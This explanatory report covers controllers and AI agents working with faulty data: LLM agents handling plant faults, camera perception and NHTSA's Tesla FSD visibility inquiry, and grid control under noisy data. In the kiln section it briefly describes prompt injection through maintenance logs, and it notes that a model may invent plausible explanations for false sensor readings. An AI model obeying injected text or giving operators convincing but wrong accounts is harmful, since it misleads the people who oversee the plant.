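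One of the faults was fouling, a layer of deposits that reduces heat transfer in a reactor. The PID loop kept opening the cooling valve further, but the temperature continued to rise. The agent then lowered the set-point for the inflow, which reduced the heat from the reaction. The reactor stabilised but produced less.

The researchers tested the design on two simulated plants. The first was a laboratory mixing unit with four tanks, which the software runs through a fixed sequence of steps. The second was a stirred-tank reactor under three PID loops. They used two small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, GPT-4o-mini (released in July 2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025), and ran each fault ten times with each model. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten:

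| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: blockage | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

In the mixing unit, the study reports that GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 60 of 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51 of 60, but these totals seem to include ten runs without a fault. In the runs with a fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 and GPT-4o-mini in 41. In the reactor, a run counted as a failure whenever the fallback took over, even if the plant kept operating. The figures therefore measure how often the language model found an acceptable solution, not how often the plant was safe.

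In the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed, but with the weakened pump it often switched on the main pump as well. Of the 184 devices it switched on in those runs, 71 should have stayed off. With the sensor fault, it sometimes sent the liquid through the bypass even though the normal route was still usable.

### Why the two results differ

The monitoring program in these experiments reported to the language model which fault had occurred. *From Detection to Action* leaves out locating the fault because diagnosis usually requires stronger open-ended reasoning and combining more evidence. In the sensor-fault runs, the model was therefore informed that a sensor had failed and had to choose a route through the plant. At RISE, the agents had to find the fault themselves.

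The design also calls the language model only after the monitoring program detects an anomaly, so a sensor that drifts within the normal pattern of signals doesn't trigger a call. For the reactor, the monitoring program checks temperature, level, flows, valve positions and whether the heat and material balances add up, so it might catch some drifts that a simple alarm would miss. However, none of the three reactor faults was a sensor fault.

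The difference in tasks seems the most likely explanation for the difference in results, but no experiment has given the same agent the same fault with and without an announcement. The plants also differed, and the models may have too. Agents also had difficulty finding faults in equipment data in *PHMForge* (Das and Patel, 2026), a set of 60 maintenance tasks with no control loop to hide the fault. The best combination of software and model, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.0, completed 68% of the tasks. Analysing engine health was the hardest kind of task, with success rates between 23.3% and 60% depending on the combination.

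### Different answers to the same readings

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt because they write one token at a time and usually pick each one at random according to calculated probabilities. Ren and colleagues count this randomness among the main obstacles to using agents in industry.

In *From Detection to Action*, GPT-4o-mini's results varied between runs of the same fault scenario. Out of ten runs per scenario, it succeeded in five with the weakened pump, six with the sensor fault and four with the stuck cooling valve. The paper does not report how much the proposed set-points varied between runs, so successful runs may also have used different commands.

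Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If five succeed, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 81%. Even if all ten succeed, the true rate could still be 70%.

GPT-4o-mini's first proposal for the stuck cooling valve failed in six of ten runs, and none of the six recovered within the limit of five further attempts. If each new attempt had independently had the same 60% chance of failure, only about 8% of those runs would have failed five more times. The model's answers varied from run to run, but feedback didn't correct the runs that started badly. GPT-4.1-mini also made mistakes with this fault, but it found an acceptable answer in every run, after about two corrections on average.

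Always choosing the most probable token makes answers more repeatable but would not correct a consistent error. A provider can also change a cloud-hosted model without notice. Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend recording the exact model version with each decision and replaying recorded faults after every update. Replaying each fault only once is weak protection, because a model that fails on a fault half the time still has a 50% chance of passing.

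The model's decision may also depend on how the software presents the numbers. The same humidity can appear in a prompt as 0.6, 60% or 60.00, as one value or as the last row of a long table, which are all different sequences of tokens. Neither *From Detection to Action* nor the report on the RISE trial measures this effect. A simple test would give a model the same readings in several formats and compare the variation in its commands with the variation when an identical prompt is repeated.

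Researchers have also not measured how often agents invent plausible explanations for false readings. In the tank with the drifting thermometer, for example, a model might attribute the extra heater power to a draught, which fits the data as well as a faulty thermometer does. *From Detection to Action* describes written explanations as useful for human oversight, and they can help an operator find a mistake in the reasoning. But an operator who reads a sensible account of a draught may be less likely to check the thermometer.

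### Seconds or minutes for each decision

On average, a run in the mixing unit took 33 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. In the reactor, the averages were 52 and 43 seconds. A single call to the model took two or three seconds. In the mixing unit, the rest of the time was spent on database queries, simulation, checks and repeated steps, so a faster model would only partly shorten a run.

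During 52 seconds at full power, the 100-litre tank warms by about 0.05 °C, while a car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 km. If the language model issued every command, the delay would also limit how strongly it could correct deviations. By the formula for the integrator, a loop that takes a reading every second and acts on it 50 seconds later is stable only if each command removes less than about 3% of the deviation. A PID loop that reacts within a second can correct much more strongly.

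This is why Vyas and colleagues leave fast control to conventional controllers. They consider cloud-hosted models suitable for batch processes and slow supervisory tasks, where a decision can take tens of seconds. They advise against a language model when the plant needs a response within milliseconds, or when fixed rules already cover the expected faults. For faster systems, *From Detection to Action* suggests working out the responses in advance.

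Lack of time probably doesn't explain the RISE result. Drying timber in a kiln usually takes days, which is slow enough for an agent to take minutes to calculate.

### What added context may correct

RISE is now working on ways to add information to industrial data about what a sensor measures, where it sits, which unit it uses and which values are plausible in that process. Elektroniktidningen gives the example of a temperature of 50 degrees, which can be normal in a timber kiln but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system.

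Such descriptions should prevent some errors. Given a sensor's unit and location, the agent can distinguish 50 °C from 50 °F and tell whether a low temperature comes from air entering or leaving the kiln. A plausible range helps it recognize that a sensor reading 400 °C is faulty. But the range does little to help it detect slow sensor drift under feedback, because the controller keeps the reading inside the range.

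To detect drift, the agent needs to know how the measurements are related. Suppose a kiln at 60 °C has a set-point of 60% relative humidity and removes moisture by letting humid air out and fresh air in. At 60% humidity, each kilogram of air carries out about 78 grams more water than it brought in. At 50%, it carries out about 63 grams. The humidity sensor now reads 10 points too high, so the true humidity is 50% when the reading is 60%:

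| | Healthy sensor | Sensor 10 points high |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity reading | 60% | 60% |
| True humidity | 60% | 50% |
| Weight lost by the timber | 75 kg an hour | 75 kg an hour |
| Air flow needed to remove it | 960 kg an hour | 1,190 kg an hour |
| Water removal implied by the reading | 75 kg an hour | 93 kg an hour |

(The drier air would also speed up drying, which the table leaves out.) With the faulty sensor, the humidity and air-flow readings imply that 93 kilograms of water leave the kiln every hour, but the timber loses only 75. An agent that has all three measurements and the equation that connects them can find the contradiction. A few lines of conventional code can too, and would do the calculation the same way every time. The agent might add more in working out which instrument is wrong, because an air-flow meter that reads 25% high would cause the same mismatch. A maintenance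 log with each instrument's last calibration date could help it decide.

The knowledge graph in *From Detection to Action* includes equations of this kind for the reactor. Vyas and colleagues say that building such a graph for a real plant is the main cost of deploying such an agent, and that people still have to check automatically extracted information when safety depends on it.

Added context can also be wrong. If the plant's records list the humidity sensor in the outgoing air when it is next to the fresh-air inlet, the agent may find a contradiction that doesn't exist. Vyas and colleagues also warn of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model receives. Anyone who can write in the maintenance logs could therefore mislead an agent that uses them to judge its sensors.

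## Driving with degraded or late perception

A timber kiln's controller can take a minute to decide, but a car at motorway speed travels several metres while its computer processes one image.

### From exposure to steering

Take a car at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) that needs 0.2 seconds to turn an image into a movement of the wheels. In that time it travels 0.2 × 30 = 6 metres. The table divides the delay into steps, with invented but plausible times:

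| Step | Time | Distance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera collects light | 10 ms | 0.3 m | Glare, dirt, fog, blur in the dark |
| The image reaches the computer | 30 ms | 0.9 m | Lost or frozen camera, wrong time stamp |
| A network interprets it | 80 ms | 2.4 m | Unfamiliar image, overloaded computer |
| Software plans a path | 30 ms | 0.9 m | Data of different ages mixed together |
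| The steering or brakes respond | 50 ms | 1.5 m | Late or lost command |

In an end-to-end design, one network does the interpreting and the planning.

Low sun drives part of the image to maximum brightness, erasing the detail there. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the image gets darker. Dirt on the lens hides the same patch in every frame. Fog reduces contrast more at greater distances, so the nearby road can look normal while a car 80 metres ahead has faded out.

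A camera failure is obvious if the image turns black. It is harder to detect if the software repeats the last good image, and after half a second a car travelling at 30 m/s is 15 metres past the position shown in that image.

Wrong time stamps matter most when a car combines sensors, such as a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If a lidar scan is 0.1 seconds older than its time stamp indicates, a car approaching at 50 metres a second appears 5 metres farther away in the scan than in the camera image. The software may then treat it as two cars, although both sensors measured correctly.

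### What a few tenths of a second cost

Suppose fog hides a stopped car until an approaching car is 80 metres away. The approaching car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can decelerate at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 75 metres to stop once it brakes.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered first | Speed at the stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | 12 km/h |
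| 0.5 s | 15 m | 39 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | 79 km/h |

The last row could represent a person who starts to react only when a warning appears. The impact speed rises so steeply because a braking car loses the most speed per metre just before it stops. Software that waits for three more images before braking, at ten images a second, will brake for shadows less often, but in this example the wait raises the impact speed from 12 to 39 km/h.

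Delay limits steering too. A common rule called pure pursuit steers the car along an arc towards a point on the lane's centre line, a distance D ahead. With v for the car's speed, y for its distance from the centre line and ψ for the angle between the car and the lane, small deviations follow

rate of change of y = v × ψ

rate of change of ψ = −(2v/D) × (ψ + y/D)

If the car uses values of y and ψ that are τ seconds old, this loop is stable only while v × τ, the distance the car travels during the delay, is less than about 0.52 × D, or roughly half the look-ahead distance. If the car travels 6 metres during the delay, D has to be at least 12 metres. If fog or glare left only the nearest 10 metres of lane usable, the car would have to slow to about 26 metres a second to stay stable, even if it measured those 10 metres accurately. Real steering needs a larger margin because the formula leaves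 out tyre slip.

This limit applies to a rule that engineers can write down. None of the delay experiments described earlier tested how much delay a driving network tolerates.

### The inquiry into Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone to detect the road and what is on it. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. It also developed a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

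The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the evaluation covered 2,410,002 vehicles and examined whether FSD reacted appropriately to reduced visibility.

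NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The vehicle count includes every model equipped with FSD, whether or not a problem occurred. The alleged defect, now more specific, is that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately, which would be a silent failure.

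NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In those, the system either missed the degradation or warned too late for the driver to react, and each time FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

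Tesla started work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after it told the agency about a fatal crash in November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. The agency's concern covers the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

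A crash rate can't be calculated from these nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The public documents also don't give the distance that cars drove with FSD in fog or glare, or the number of crashes that human drivers had in the same conditions.

### The driver's part

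FSD needs a driver to supervise it continuously. Topka (2025), writing to Tesla as head of the agency's defects office, noted that the company's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. An attentive driver can notice fog without an alert, but one who sees the car ahead clearly cannot tell that the cameras no longer detect it unless FSD shows this or starts to drive oddly.

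In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks Tesla to account for public statements that seem to go beyond the manuals. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, answered a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight with "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

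In several requests, the agency asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could use those figures to fill in the braking table for a real car.

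In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency also asks why Tesla made these changes and requests any tests of how they affected drivers. Without a chime, a driver looking away from the screen may miss the alert even if it appears in time.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that a capability it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. NHTSA has asked for test results and for a list of the cars and software versions that have it. Even if the capability works against glare, it would not address the crashes in fog and dust.

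### Where the inquiry stands

NHTSA has not found a defect. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the record of crashes and the list of changes to the system. Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis in an overview published after a crash on 13 October.

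That October crash, in Fairfield, California, is not one of the nine. A Tesla hit a parked patrol car, and the Tesla's driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played any part.

Outsiders may not be able to check much of what Tesla has submitted. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response, so that response has no public version.

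Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of users on 21 November 2026. Tesla claims in the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), that this version handles speed better in bad weather. A car that slows down in fog has more time to react, but the claim comes from the manufacturer and concerns how the car drives, whereas the inquiry is about detection and warnings.

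### Corrupted data on a real car

Crash investigators have to reconstruct what reached the cameras, but researchers can corrupt the sensor data themselves and compare the result with normal driving. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) did this on a full-size Volkswagen Passat, altering camera images in 41 ways and lidar scans in 31.

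They first applied each alteration to recorded data and measured how the software's output changed. They then replayed recordings on the car's own computers to see which alterations ran fast enough, because a slow one would have delayed the data as well as imitating fog or rain. Finally, they altered live sensor data while the car drove itself along a public street with a 30 km/h limit, three curves, parked cars and no lane markings.

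A small neural network turned the camera images directly into steering commands. It was trained on 292,000 pairs of images and commands from 150 drives. The conventional lidar system grouped laser returns into objects and planned a path around them.

Models that simulated the physics of bad weather in full were too slow to run live, so the team used simpler versions. In fog, for example, a laser return from distance d survives with probability

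P(d) = e^(−αd)

where a larger α means denser fog. If half the returns survive from 30 metres, a quarter survive from 60 metres and a tenth from 100 metres. The software also adds false returns close to the car, as real fog does.

Results on recorded data poorly predicted how the car drove. Some alterations that looked mild in the recordings made the car leave its lane or collide, while others changed the software's output strongly but had little visible effect on the driving. With the camera network, steering could be unstable even when the average error was low. Lidar damage affected perception more consistently. The system detected fewer objects but located the ones it did detect fairly accurately. But the loss of detections only weakly predicted whether the car would fail.

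The average size of a steering error can mislead, because errors with the same average can move a car sideways by very different distances. Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles is travelling at 30 km/h, and its steering angle is wrong by 1 degree in every frame, at ten frames a second. If the error switches between left and right from one frame to the next, the car moves about 4 centimetres sideways in two seconds. If the error always points left, the car moves 87 centimetres in that time unless something corrects it.

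Detection rates also don't reflect how much each missed object matters to safety. With nine distant parked cars and one car in its path, a system that detects only the car in its path has a detection rate of 10% and drives safely, while a system that misses only that car scores 90% and crashes.

The experiment's network is much smaller than commercial driving networks, and 30 km/h is slow enough to hide some effects of delay. The camera and lidar systems used different software and drove different routes, so the results can't be used to rank the two sensors. Lambertenghi and colleagues made the camera network more robust to rain, glare and sensor artefacts by training it further on altered images, and it still drove as well as before in normal conditions.

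### When only part of the data is bad

A car with both a camera and a lidar can rely on one when the other fails. If a sensor stops working completely, the software can easily ignore it. Partial damage is harder to handle. If mud covers a tenth of the camera lens, ignoring the camera discards the other nine-tenths of the image, which may include a traffic light. The lidar cannot detect whether the light is red or green because it measures distance.

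Ordinary fusion networks learn to weight features from the two sensors according to how much they matter for driving. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that these weights depend on what the features contain, not on whether the sensor was working at that spot. Damage in one part of the image can then spread through the combined data and shift the planned path.

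Their design estimates the reliability of each small region. During training, software damages the images and scans in 13 ways, such as mud on the lens, glare, a blocked sector of the lidar's view or false returns from dust. Because the software causes the damage, it can record exactly where it is and how severe. The network learns to give damaged regions a higher variance V, which stands for unreliability. When the car drives, the network multiplies the features from each region by a weight of the form

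e^(−η × V)

where training sets η. With η = 1, a clean region with V = 0.1 keeps 90% of its strength, and a muddy one with V = 3 keeps 5%.

Another set of weights divides trust between the camera and the lidar as a whole. These weights add up to one, so they can shift trust from one sensor to the other but cannot represent both being bad. The design therefore separately outputs the uncertainty of the planned path, which rises when the damage is severe or affects both sensors.

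Tao and colleagues tested the design on the Longest6 benchmark in CARLA, a driving simulator. They simulated damage to the camera, the lidar or both, and measured how much of the route the car completed and how many infractions it committed. These are driving outcomes, unlike the detection scores that predicted little on the Passat. In all three conditions, the design did better than the fusion methods they compared it with.

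The test used routes and levels of damage that were absent from training, but mostly the same types of fault. The team warns that its list of faults is not a complete model of real sensor failures. If a real fault left the image looking clean, as a frozen frame does, the network might assign the image a low variance and keep relying on it.

### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Radar waves are much longer than light waves, so they pass through fog and dust that scatter light. A car with radar can therefore detect a vehicle that its cameras have lost. Radar also measures relative speed directly, but it captures little detail and often has difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or a metal sign. Lidar gives precise shapes but loses range in fog because it uses light.

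Musk, however, has argued that conflicting data from several sensors confuse a driving system and create more risk than relying on one kind of sensor. This account comes from *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated, so it may not give his reasoning exactly. According to the article, most leading Chinese carmakers take the opposite approach and use lidar as a backup for bad conditions.

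The argument deserves an answer on its merits. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles and reports one on 0.1% of empty stretches of road, while a radar misses 5% and gives a false report on 1%. If their errors are independent, the rule that combines them matters a great deal:

| The car brakes when | Missed obstacles | Braking on empty stretches |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports an obstacle | 1% | 0.1% |
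| The radar reports an obstacle | 5% | 1% |
| Either reports one | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Both report one | 5.95% | 0.001% |

A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle misses almost none, but it does eleven times as much false braking as with the camera alone. Requiring both sensors to detect the obstacle nearly eliminates false braking, but the car then misses more obstacles than with either sensor alone. So a second sensor can make a car worse, as Musk argues, if the designers choose the wrong braking rule. Sensors can also disagree when neither is faulty, as with the mistimed lidar scan.

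False braking can also cause a crash, because a following car may not stop in time. NHTSA investigated complaints about unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas for four years and closed the case on 2 July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In a letter on the visibility case that same day, NHTSA asked Tesla what it had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real cases. Camera-only cars face the same trade-off between false braking and missed cases within a single sensor.

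Sensor disagreement is a weaker argument against fusion when the system judges how reliable each sensor is at the moment, because it can then rely on the camera in clear air and on the radar in fog. Disagreement is also useful as a warning. If the radar detects another vehicle and the camera doesn't, the car can slow down before it determines which sensor is right. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views or successive images, but glare or fog may affect all of them at once.

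Neither the Passat experiment nor the simulation settles the dispute, because neither compared a well-designed camera-only system with the same system plus radar. The inquiry might provide relevant evidence. Tesla's answers to the preliminary evaluation included an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of camera-only driving in the nine crashes, and has requested the test records behind it. The test results can't be inferred from the title, even though it sounds damaging.

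### Causes that affect every sensor

The 0.05% rate of missed obstacles assumes that the two sensors err independently. If a single cause instead disabled both the camera and the radar in 0.5% of encounters, while each sensor's total error rate stayed the same, a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle would miss just over 0.5% of obstacles, about ten times as many as before.

Dense fog can be a common cause of faults in cameras and lidar. Strong sunlight also affects both, saturating camera images and adding noise and false returns to lidar scans. Inside the car, the sensors may share a power supply, a clock or a computer. If the computer slows down, data from every sensor arrive late together and may still agree with each other. A fusion network can also be a common cause, since an error in its training affects the result no matter how many sensors feed it.

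With FSD, the driver is the backup for the cameras, but glare and fog impair the driver's eyes too. A cabin camera monitors the driver, but according to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual says that this monitoring does not work in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun could therefore dazzle the front cameras and the driver at the same time, and could also disable the monitoring if the driver puts on sunglasses. Tesla's notes for version 15 claim that monitoring now works more often with sunglasses and hats, but say that it is less strict in the driving profiles for higher speeds.

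## Energy scheduling and grid control with poor data

Half a second's delay can cause a crash on a motorway, but it makes no difference to a program that decides every five minutes how much each power station should generate. An electricity system has controllers at both extremes and several in between:

| Task | Time between commands | Most damaging data fault |
|---|---|---|
| Damping swings between generators | Hundredths of a second | A delay of a few tenths of a second |
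| Holding the voltage | Seconds to minutes | A voltmeter with a constant error |
| Dispatching generators and batteries | Minutes to hours | A wrong figure for demand or stored energy |
| Heating and cooling buildings | Minutes | A false but plausible temperature |

The last column is a judgement based on how each loop works, not a measured ranking.

### Damping power swings

Generators at opposite ends of long transmission lines can swing against each other. One group speeds up slightly while the other slows down, then they switch, and the cycle repeats roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If nothing damps these swings, they can grow until protective equipment disconnects lines. A wide-area damping controller receives speed measurements from distant generators and adjusts voltage or power to oppose the swing.

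Its push has to arrive at the right point in the swing. Suppose the speed deviation follows cos(2πft), where f is the number of swings per second, and the controller pushes back in proportion to the speed τ seconds ago. Averaged over a whole swing, the energy it removes, relative to a push without delay, is

cos(2πfτ)

| Delay | 0.5 swings a second | 1.5 swings a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
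| 0.1 s | 95% | 59% |
| 0.2 s | 81% | −31% |
| 0.3 s | 59% | −95% |

A negative value means that the push adds energy to the swing. The formula assumes that the push is too weak to change the swing's frequency. A delay of 0.3 seconds is a thousandth of the five-minute interval between dispatch decisions, but it almost exactly reverses the damping of the faster swing.

Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a damping controller on the IEEE 68-bus system, a simplified model of the New York and New England grids. A bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect. The model has 16 generators in five areas, and the team added three power converters that can quickly change their power output. Controllers exchanged data only between neighbouring areas and acted every 0.01 seconds. Reinforcement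 learning adjusted a table of gains, rather than a neural network, using a model of the grid.

A conventional delay compensator estimates each message's delay from its time stamp and corrects for it. Kwon and colleagues avoided the estimate. Their training assigns a cost to the generators' deviations from normal operation and minimises the average of this cost plus the control effort, subject to

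average of (cost of deviations − its expected value)² ≤ 0.5

The limit penalises controllers that do well on average but occasionally allow large swings. Training gave a value of 0.84 without the limit and 0.48 with it.

The study's eigenvalues, which describe how fast each swing dies out, show the effect. After one full cycle, this much of a swing remains:

| Swings per second | Trained without the limit | Trained with the limit |
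|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 19% |
| 0.84 | 64% | 58% |
| About 1.5 | 90% | 85% |

These figures apply to a grid without delay. To test delay, Kwon and colleagues gave each link a fixed random delay of up to 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10 seconds. Over 100 simulated disturbances at each setting, the limit slightly raised the average total cost but greatly reduced the spread and maximum.

The study also compared its learned controller with two delay compensators, one that misjudged the delay by up to 15% and another by up to 30%. In a worst-case run with delays of up to 0.10 seconds, the learned controller kept the frequency steadiest. The compensator with the larger error let the frequency deviate further and took longer to settle. The comparison did not include a compensator with an accurate delay estimate, so it doesn't show that learning beats conventional damping when the time stamps are right.

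To simulate communication failures, the team dropped between 2.5% and 10% of messages at random and repeated the last value. Frequency deviations grew with the loss rate but stayed smaller with the limit than without it. This test is milder than a cut cable, which stops all messages until someone repairs it. If each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost, ten losses in a row, a gap of 0.1 seconds, would occur about once in three and a half years on a given link.

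### Holding the voltage

Solar panels raise the local voltage at midday, and demand lowers it in the evening. The inverters that connect the panels to the grid can counter both effects with reactive power, which changes the voltage without delivering net energy.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, simulated this on a 49-bus model of the campus grid at the University of California, San Diego. Thirteen solar generators had neural-network controllers whose structure guarantees a stable loop in a linear approximation of the grid. Using scaled real data from the campus, the team trained the controllers on the first 22 days of February 2020 to imitate an optimiser that used data from the whole grid, then tested them on 29 February.

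They trained a separate set of controllers for each of four levels of communication, then added random errors to the voltage readings. The cost combines voltage deviations and power losses over the day:

| Voltages each controller receives | No noise | 0.5% noise | 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own | 0.7719 | 0.7728 | 0.7751 |
| Those of a small group | 0.7575 | 0.7580 | 0.7598 |
| Those of a large group | 0.7211 | 0.7215 | 0.7233 |
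| All 13 | 0.6987 | 0.6987 | 0.6994 |

The cost was 2.3757 without any control and 0.4556 with the optimiser. Controllers with only a local voltmeter cut the cost by two-thirds, and full communication cut the remaining cost by 9%. Noise of 1%, which Yuan and colleagues describe as the largest error that power systems allow, raised the cost by at most 0.4%.

The design explains part of this tolerance. At each update, the reactive power moves only a tenth of the way towards the network's output. If the errors are independent from one update to the next, this averaging cuts their standard deviation to √(0.1/1.9), or 23%, of its original value, ignoring feedback through the grid. Averaging doesn't reduce the error of a voltmeter that always reads 1% high. If the grid permits deviations of 5%, that bias uses up a fifth of the margin. The test covered only random errors, so it can't show how the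 controllers would perform with a biased meter.

It also doesn't show what happens when a link fails. The controllers in the first row were trained with only their own voltage, but a controller trained with all 13 voltages would suddenly lose 12 of its inputs and might then do worse than one that never had them.

### A battery with less charge than reported

In scheduling, a small constant error can build up for days. Battery software often can't measure stored energy directly, so it keeps a running total:

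stored energy = previous value + energy charged − energy discharged

Ignoring losses, if the power meter reads 0.15 kW too high in the charging direction, the energy total will be 15 kWh too high after 100 hours. Independent hourly errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 kW would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 1.5 kWh.

Take a 100 kWh battery with a permitted minimum charge of 15%. Its true charge is 20%, but the reported charge is 35%. The scheduler therefore calculates that it can discharge 20 kWh, when only 5 kWh is available. The building expects to need 30 kW for four hours in the evening, and its grid connection allows 25 kW, so the scheduler plans to take the other 5 kW from the battery:

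| Time | Reported charge | True charge if the plan continues |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 35% | 20% |
| 18:00 | 30% | 15% |
| 19:00 | 25% | 10% |
| 20:00 | 20% | 5% |
| 21:00 | 15% | 0% |

The schedule looks ordinary, with a modest discharge rate and a reported charge that never falls below its minimum. The demand forecast, the learned part of this scheduler, is exactly right. Replanning every hour doesn't help, because the reported charge falls just as planned.

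If the battery's protection uses the same false total, the battery runs down to zero. If it measures the cells independently and cuts off at a true charge of 15%, the battery stops at 18:00, leaving 15 kWh of the planned energy undelivered. The building must then switch off equipment or exceed its connection limit for three hours. The cut-off is also the first visible sign of the error, because the battery delivers nothing while its reported charge is 30%.

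Raising the reported minimum to 30% would prevent the shortfall, but it would also make 15 kWh of the battery unusable on every day when the reading was right.

### One grid controller, three versions of demand

Wrong demand figures also affect storage. If the controller underestimates demand, generators produce too little and the battery has to supply the rest. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* by changing only the demand data that a trained controller received.

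Their simulated network has 36 substations, 59 lines, 37 loads, 22 generators and one storage unit of 2,000 MWh. A line trips after 30 minutes of overload. Every five minutes, the policy sets ten of the generators to one of five power levels and can reconnect a line that has tripped. The other 12 generators vary like wind or solar power. The team trained five policies with PPO on true demand, for two million steps each, and then stopped all learning.

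Each policy then ran on the same simulated days with three versions of demand: an uncorrected forecast, a corrected forecast and the true demand. The corrected forecast came from an Ensemble Score Filter, which does the same job as a Kalman filter but allows for errors that don't follow a bell curve. It keeps 50 estimates of current demand, updates them with the forecast, adjusts them towards noisy measurements and gives the policy their average. A complete run lasted 3,000 steps, or about ten days.

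| | Uncorrected | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand as in training** | | | |
| Average error per substation | 5.2 MW | 3.9 MW | 0 |
| Score | 2,769 | 2,859 | 2,913 |
| Steps with a line above 80% of its limit | 58 | 45 | 34 |
| **Demand varying 40% more** | | | |
| Average error per substation | 6.5 MW | 4.8 MW | 0 |
| Score | 2,473 | 2,751 | 2,809 |
| Complete runs, out of 50 | 45 | 48 | 49 |

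When demand was similar to that in training, every run reached the end, and the correction improved the score by about 3%. When demand varied more, the correction improved the score by 11%, and fewer runs ended early. With the correction, the average score was higher in nine of the ten demand scenarios. But the uncorrected version did not use the measurements at all, so the experiment shows that using noisy measurements helps, not that this filter works better than a simpler one.

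In a separate test with a fixed rule instead of a learned policy, the forecast was wrong by 7.1 MW per load but by 151 MW in total. Independent errors across the 37 loads would have added up to about 43 MW. Demand in that test rose and fell together across the network, as it does in a real heatwave, so the errors mostly had the same sign. Generation has to match total demand, so shared errors harm dispatch much more than independent errors of the same size.

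The learned policies coped with wrong demand far better than simple rules did. A rule that only matched generation to current demand lasted an average of 679 steps with the forecast, 1,627 with corrected data and 2,106 with true data. Most of that advantage may have come from how the policies treated storage, because their training rewarded them for keeping it between 40% and 60% full. Hu and colleagues also wrote a rule that steers storage towards half full, using

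extra generation = (half the capacity − stored energy) / 12 hours

up to 100 MW in either direction. With true demand, this rule completed all five of its runs and scored 2,952, slightly more than the learned policies. They did not run it with wrong demand, which would have shown how much of the tolerance came from learning.

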